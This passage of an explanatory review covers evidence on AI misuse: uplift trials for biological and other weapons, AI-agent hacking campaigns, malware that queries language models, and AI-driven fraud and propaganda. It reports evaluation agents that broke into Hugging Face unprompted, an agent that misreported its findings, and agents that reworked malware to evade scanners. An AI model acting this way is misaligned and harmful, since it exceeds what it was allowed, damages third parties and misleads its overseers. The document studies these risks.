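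Amazon later ran a much larger version. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with little relevant training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Experts graded the plans without knowing which writers had used an unreleased Amazon model. An improvement counted as material uplift if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written with AI from the start and in plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans met these thresholds, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

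The experts who graded the plans could only guess whether they would work, because nobody could test them. Their grades also cannot account for mistakes a novice would make in carrying out a good plan.

### Biology on a computer and in the laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that this did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Two trials published in February 2026 tested this, with very different results.

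The first experiment took place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI got just over 17% of the answers right, against about 5% for those with only the internet, an uplift of about 3.5 times. Others usually quote 4.16, which is higher because it is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The study was small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific and technical ones.

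Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the second trial, which included the cell-growing task. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Four of its 77 members (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people (6.6%) who had only the internet.

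This is an uplift of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated an uplift of about 1.4, though AI may still have had no effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

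Part of the gap between the two trials comes from the tasks. The computer trial required only typed answers, while the laboratory trial also required people to handle material correctly for days. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Experts had also written the computer trial's problems in advance, whereas the laboratory novices had to work out what to ask.

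The models' mistakes explain more of the gap than it first seemed. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 went on to use the right materials and method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the other participants. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have raised the whole group's success rate to 41%.

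The reanalysis suggests that many novices failed because they could not recognise a wrong answer, as the December 2023 CETaS report had anticipated. That obstacle shrinks as models make fewer mistakes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak doubt that practical work is as large a barrier as many people assume, and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

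### How much weight the trials can bear

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, called the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". It contrasted an Anthropic trial that found substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon with earlier studies that found little or none. The earlier studies were small and soon out of date. The report did not include the Active Site results, which came out the same month. It also said that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

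Nobody can ethically run a trial of a real attack, and researchers who came close to doing so might break national security laws or weapons treaties. Researchers instead use harmless laboratory work, exam-style problems and written plans, each of which covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site, for instance, supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

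Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. An attacker might work for years instead of eight weeks, or might already have some training. But volunteers do not have to hide what they are doing.

It is easy to read too much into a null result from a small trial. In a survey, experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 27% of Active Site's AI group and 12% of the control group would finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing in advance the smallest effect that would be dangerous, such as a fivefold uplift, and then testing whether the data rule it out. Active Site's result rules out a fivefold uplift on its core tasks, but not a doubling.

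A large uplift in the laboratory would also raise the danger by a smaller factor, according to forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Trial results also go out of date quickly. Active Site's participants used models from the middle of 2025, and developers had released better ones by the time Hong and colleagues published. The right comparison is changing too. Reflection, an AI company, ran a small trial for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that compared novices using its new model with novices using an existing one, Kimi K3, to find out what releasing another model would add. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection's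 laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

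## What attackers, extremists and fraudsters have been seen to do

Attackers seldom explain their methods, so what the public knows about misuse depends on what others can observe. AI companies can read what people type into their own models, but not what anyone types into a rival's model or an open-weight model on a private computer. Security investigators can examine the network and the code left behind after a break-in, but they usually have to infer whether AI wrote the code. Neither group can tell how well the same attacker would have done without AI.

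### Break-ins carried out mostly by AI agents

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

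Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied on ordinary open-source security tools and wrote little malware. The campaign met two of the 2024 paper's conditions for malicious code (cooperation between AI systems and the use of programming tools) but not a third, the autonomous writing of sophisticated malware.

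A year later, criminals and individuals were also using the method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the four below.

| Who used Claude | Reported scale | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran much of the phishing and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
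| A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched security products for unknown flaws, even while the team was away |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | One break-in exposed data from about 200 customers of a software company | Did nearly all the work in that theft |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Helped to build the attack tools and a searchable database of stolen personal data |

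The hacktivist case is the hardest to reconcile with the CETaS argument about readiness to adopt, because one motivated person ran a campaign that Anthropic thinks would once have needed a team. But Anthropic had no comparison group, and it chose these cases because they were unusual. A broader sample covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This sample is still limited to accounts that Anthropic caught.

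Most of the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. The exceptions are evidence against the June 2024 view that models could not find new flaws. The Chinese-speaking team's system produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, and the hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw to take over at least four websites. Attacks in which the AI acted more autonomously were not always more harmful. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

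The Russian case also provides evidence about stealth, which AISI's tests did not settle. The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, altered it until the products no longer detected it. This goes beyond what Mercer and Watson thought possible, though evading a scanner is easier than hiding from a security team that is watching the network.

In late 2026, Google's investigators found a more autonomous operation. On an exposed server, several AI agents compared popular web software before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), Google had not previously seen attackers automate this work without a human in the loop. The server held both stolen data and conventional hacking scripts, so the find does not show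 how many break-ins the agents achieved by themselves. Google added that the agent frameworks attackers currently use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

Speed is the best-documented change. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another case from Google in which attackers used agents to plan, build and run a mass password-theft campaign in under six hours. Markovic reports that Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The CETaS forecast would predict a jump of that size, but the count covers only one month, does not separate AI-built exploits from others, and measures exploits rather than losses.

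The clearest example of cooperation between AI systems came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. No malicious human directed them, so the CETaS paper, which is framed around malicious actors, does not obviously cover such a case.

### Malware that calls a language model while it runs

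In June 2024 Mercer and Watson predicted malware that would write its own payloads, the parts of a malicious program that do the damage. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had begun to use AI-enabled malware that changed its behaviour while running.

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how two such programs work. HONESTCUE uses Google's Gemini model to generate code that disguises it from security software, so it can look different each time it is used. PROMPTSPY infects Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returns the places to tap or swipe, so the malware can operate the phone without a person giving each command.

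HONESTCUE comes close to Mercer and Watson's prediction, although it uses a model to help it hide, not to find new ways to attack. The prediction did not describe malware like PROMPTSPY, which uses a model to make decisions rather than to write code. Both depend on a commercial service whose provider can cut them off, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTSPY. That protection is only partial, since PROMPTSPY's operators can send infected phones new access keys, and other malware could use an open-weight model.

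Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, though an attacker would still have needed a valid password. Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no conversations to read and judged from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

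### The PHP flaws and the Binance theft

Defenders had their biggest scare in October 2026, over two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws had existed for more than a decade. Researchers had noticed bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers could not exploit them, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. In 2026 researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits. They reported the problem to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the software and released fixes on 21 October.

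Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October and describes "mass activity" soon after the fixes came out. In late October, however, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the feared wave of break-ins had not appeared. Attackers still did serious damage. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that they had compromised 24 firewalls, hit targets in four countries and breached a network linked to the US government.

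By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The question is hard to settle, because a successful emergency response and an exaggerated threat would both leave few victims. The episode does show that AI can turn bugs that experts had set aside into working exploits. In this case, researchers used it to do so and reported the bugs. The public accounts do not establish how much the attackers relied on AI.

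The Binance theft was far more costly, and AI's part in it is harder to assess. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in late October, and The Record reported in November 2026 that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that month that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, sham job interviews and a hijacked AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI.

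If Segal is right, the theft provides little evidence about whether AI makes attackers more skilled. It may still be important evidence about AI risk, because a company that gives an AI tool access to valuable systems gives thieves another way in. The CETaS conditions for malicious code mostly concern what attackers' own AI can do. Their closest match to this danger is the paper's warning about over-reliance on AI.

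### Why terrorists have been slower than criminals

The July 2024 paper described terrorists' experiments with generative AI as low-stakes and low-impact. David Wells, a former head of research at the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, found much the same in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025). He relied on public cases, so he could not include plots that the authorities had kept secret.

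Islamic State's Khorasan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim responsibility for attacks in the spring of 2024, but did not go on to use them regularly. Most other AI propaganda for Islamic State came from supporters, not official accounts. The far right used AI images and videos more widely, as a participant in the December 2023 CETaS workshop had expected. Even so, AI content appeared in only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025.

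Wells tested several explanations for terrorists' slow uptake of AI by comparing them with organised criminals, who took it up much faster. Two explanations fit this comparison better than the others. Terrorists have ideological objections that most criminals do not share, and their existing methods may already serve them well enough. Both explanations are consistent with the CETaS argument about readiness. A lack of skills or money is less likely to be the reason, because many AI tools are free and easy to use. Countermeasures are also a less likely reason, because content moderators are unlikely to be stopping AI propaganda while so much ordinary propaganda gets through. Age and hierarchy are less likely to have made terrorist groups slow to see the opportunity, because some old, hierarchical criminal groups have adopted AI successfully.

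Other sceptics argue from history that AI has not fundamentally changed terrorism. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but for attacks they prefer whatever is cheap, reliable and close at hand, such as knives and vehicles. Western leaders warned for years about terrorist cyberattacks, yet researchers cannot confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. The sceptics also doubt that more propaganda will produce many more recruits, since people's attention is limited and everyone else can now produce more material too.

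AI could weaken the historical case by changing what attackers have close at hand. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that lack of skill has held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation, and that AI is closing the skill gap. A chatbot may be able to tell an isolated person why an attempt failed, which a manual cannot do, and each failure it prevents makes that person less likely to give up.

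Klempner supports this with a rule of thumb that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. By this rule, an AI that halved the effort would double the number who carried on. The rule makes even modest help look dangerous, but applying it requires an estimate of how much effort AI saves, which Klempner does not provide.

His evidence comes from tests that his employer, the AI safety company Alice, ran in February 2026. Its staff posed as lone attackers and got detailed answers from leading models. Alice's scientists judged some of these answers both highly unsafe and usable. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions or compared them with what a search engine would have provided. The laboratory trials found that novices often failed even with a model's help, so advice that looks usable is weak evidence that someone could make a working weapon from it.

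### What chatbots contributed to real attacks

Wells discusses three cases from 2025. In January, a person who died in an explosion in Las Vegas had used generative AI in planning it. In May, a 16-year-old who carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, had used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. In June, a person arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York claimed to have "used AI" to help make it.

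The New York case is the closest to what Klempner fears, but the evidence is the suspect's own claim, which does not show whether the advice was correct or necessary. Wells concluded that AI did not appear to supply a capability that would have been difficult to get elsewhere in any of the three cases, and he thought it unclear whether at least two of them were terrorism. The Windsor Castle intruder got emotional support from his chatbot, not technical knowledge. AI's documented contributions so far are help with research and writing, and encouragement.

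These cases support the sceptics, but only for the models of the time. They are little guide to what a determined person could do with a model from late 2026. More cases will probably follow whether or not AI makes attackers more capable, because, as Wells points out, many people now use chatbots instead of search engines. A rising count would therefore prove little about whether AI helps attackers. To establish that, investigators would need to report what the attacker asked, what the model answered, and whether the attacker could have managed without it.

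Companies have also recorded a few attempts that never became attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down efforts to use Claude for weapons software and biological research. These cases show that some people were willing to try, which matters for an argument about readiness, but they don't show that Claude would have brought them much closer to a weapon.

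### Fraud and influence campaigns

Fraudsters have used AI much as the December 2023 report expected, to work faster and reach more victims. In March 2025 CETaS published *AI and Serious Online Crime*, which found that AI was accelerating financial crime, phishing and romance scams, and that British police were poorly equipped to respond. Janjeva co-wrote both reports, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Wells, who worked on neither, agreed that deepfakes and AI-assisted deception had made several kinds of fraud easier. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users, and a criminal group that used bots to open verified accounts in bulk. None of this shows how much more money victims lost because of AI.

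The December 2023 report's doubts about disinformation have proved as useful as its warnings. CETaS researchers studying the 2024 elections identified 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. They could count only content they could recognise as AI-made. In their final report, they found no evidence that such material had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, partly because there was too little data to tell.

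A government interviewee told CETaS in 2023 that distribution was the real difficulty, and two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report support this. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most drew little visible response. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached a wider audience because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. Anthropic cannot track a campaign once the content leaves its platform, so it judged audiences from public sources. It also stopped the advertising agency's network before the network could build a following.

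OpenAI's October 2026 findings, as The Record reported them, were similar. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, while their AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention. Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. But the Russians had also set up a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for.
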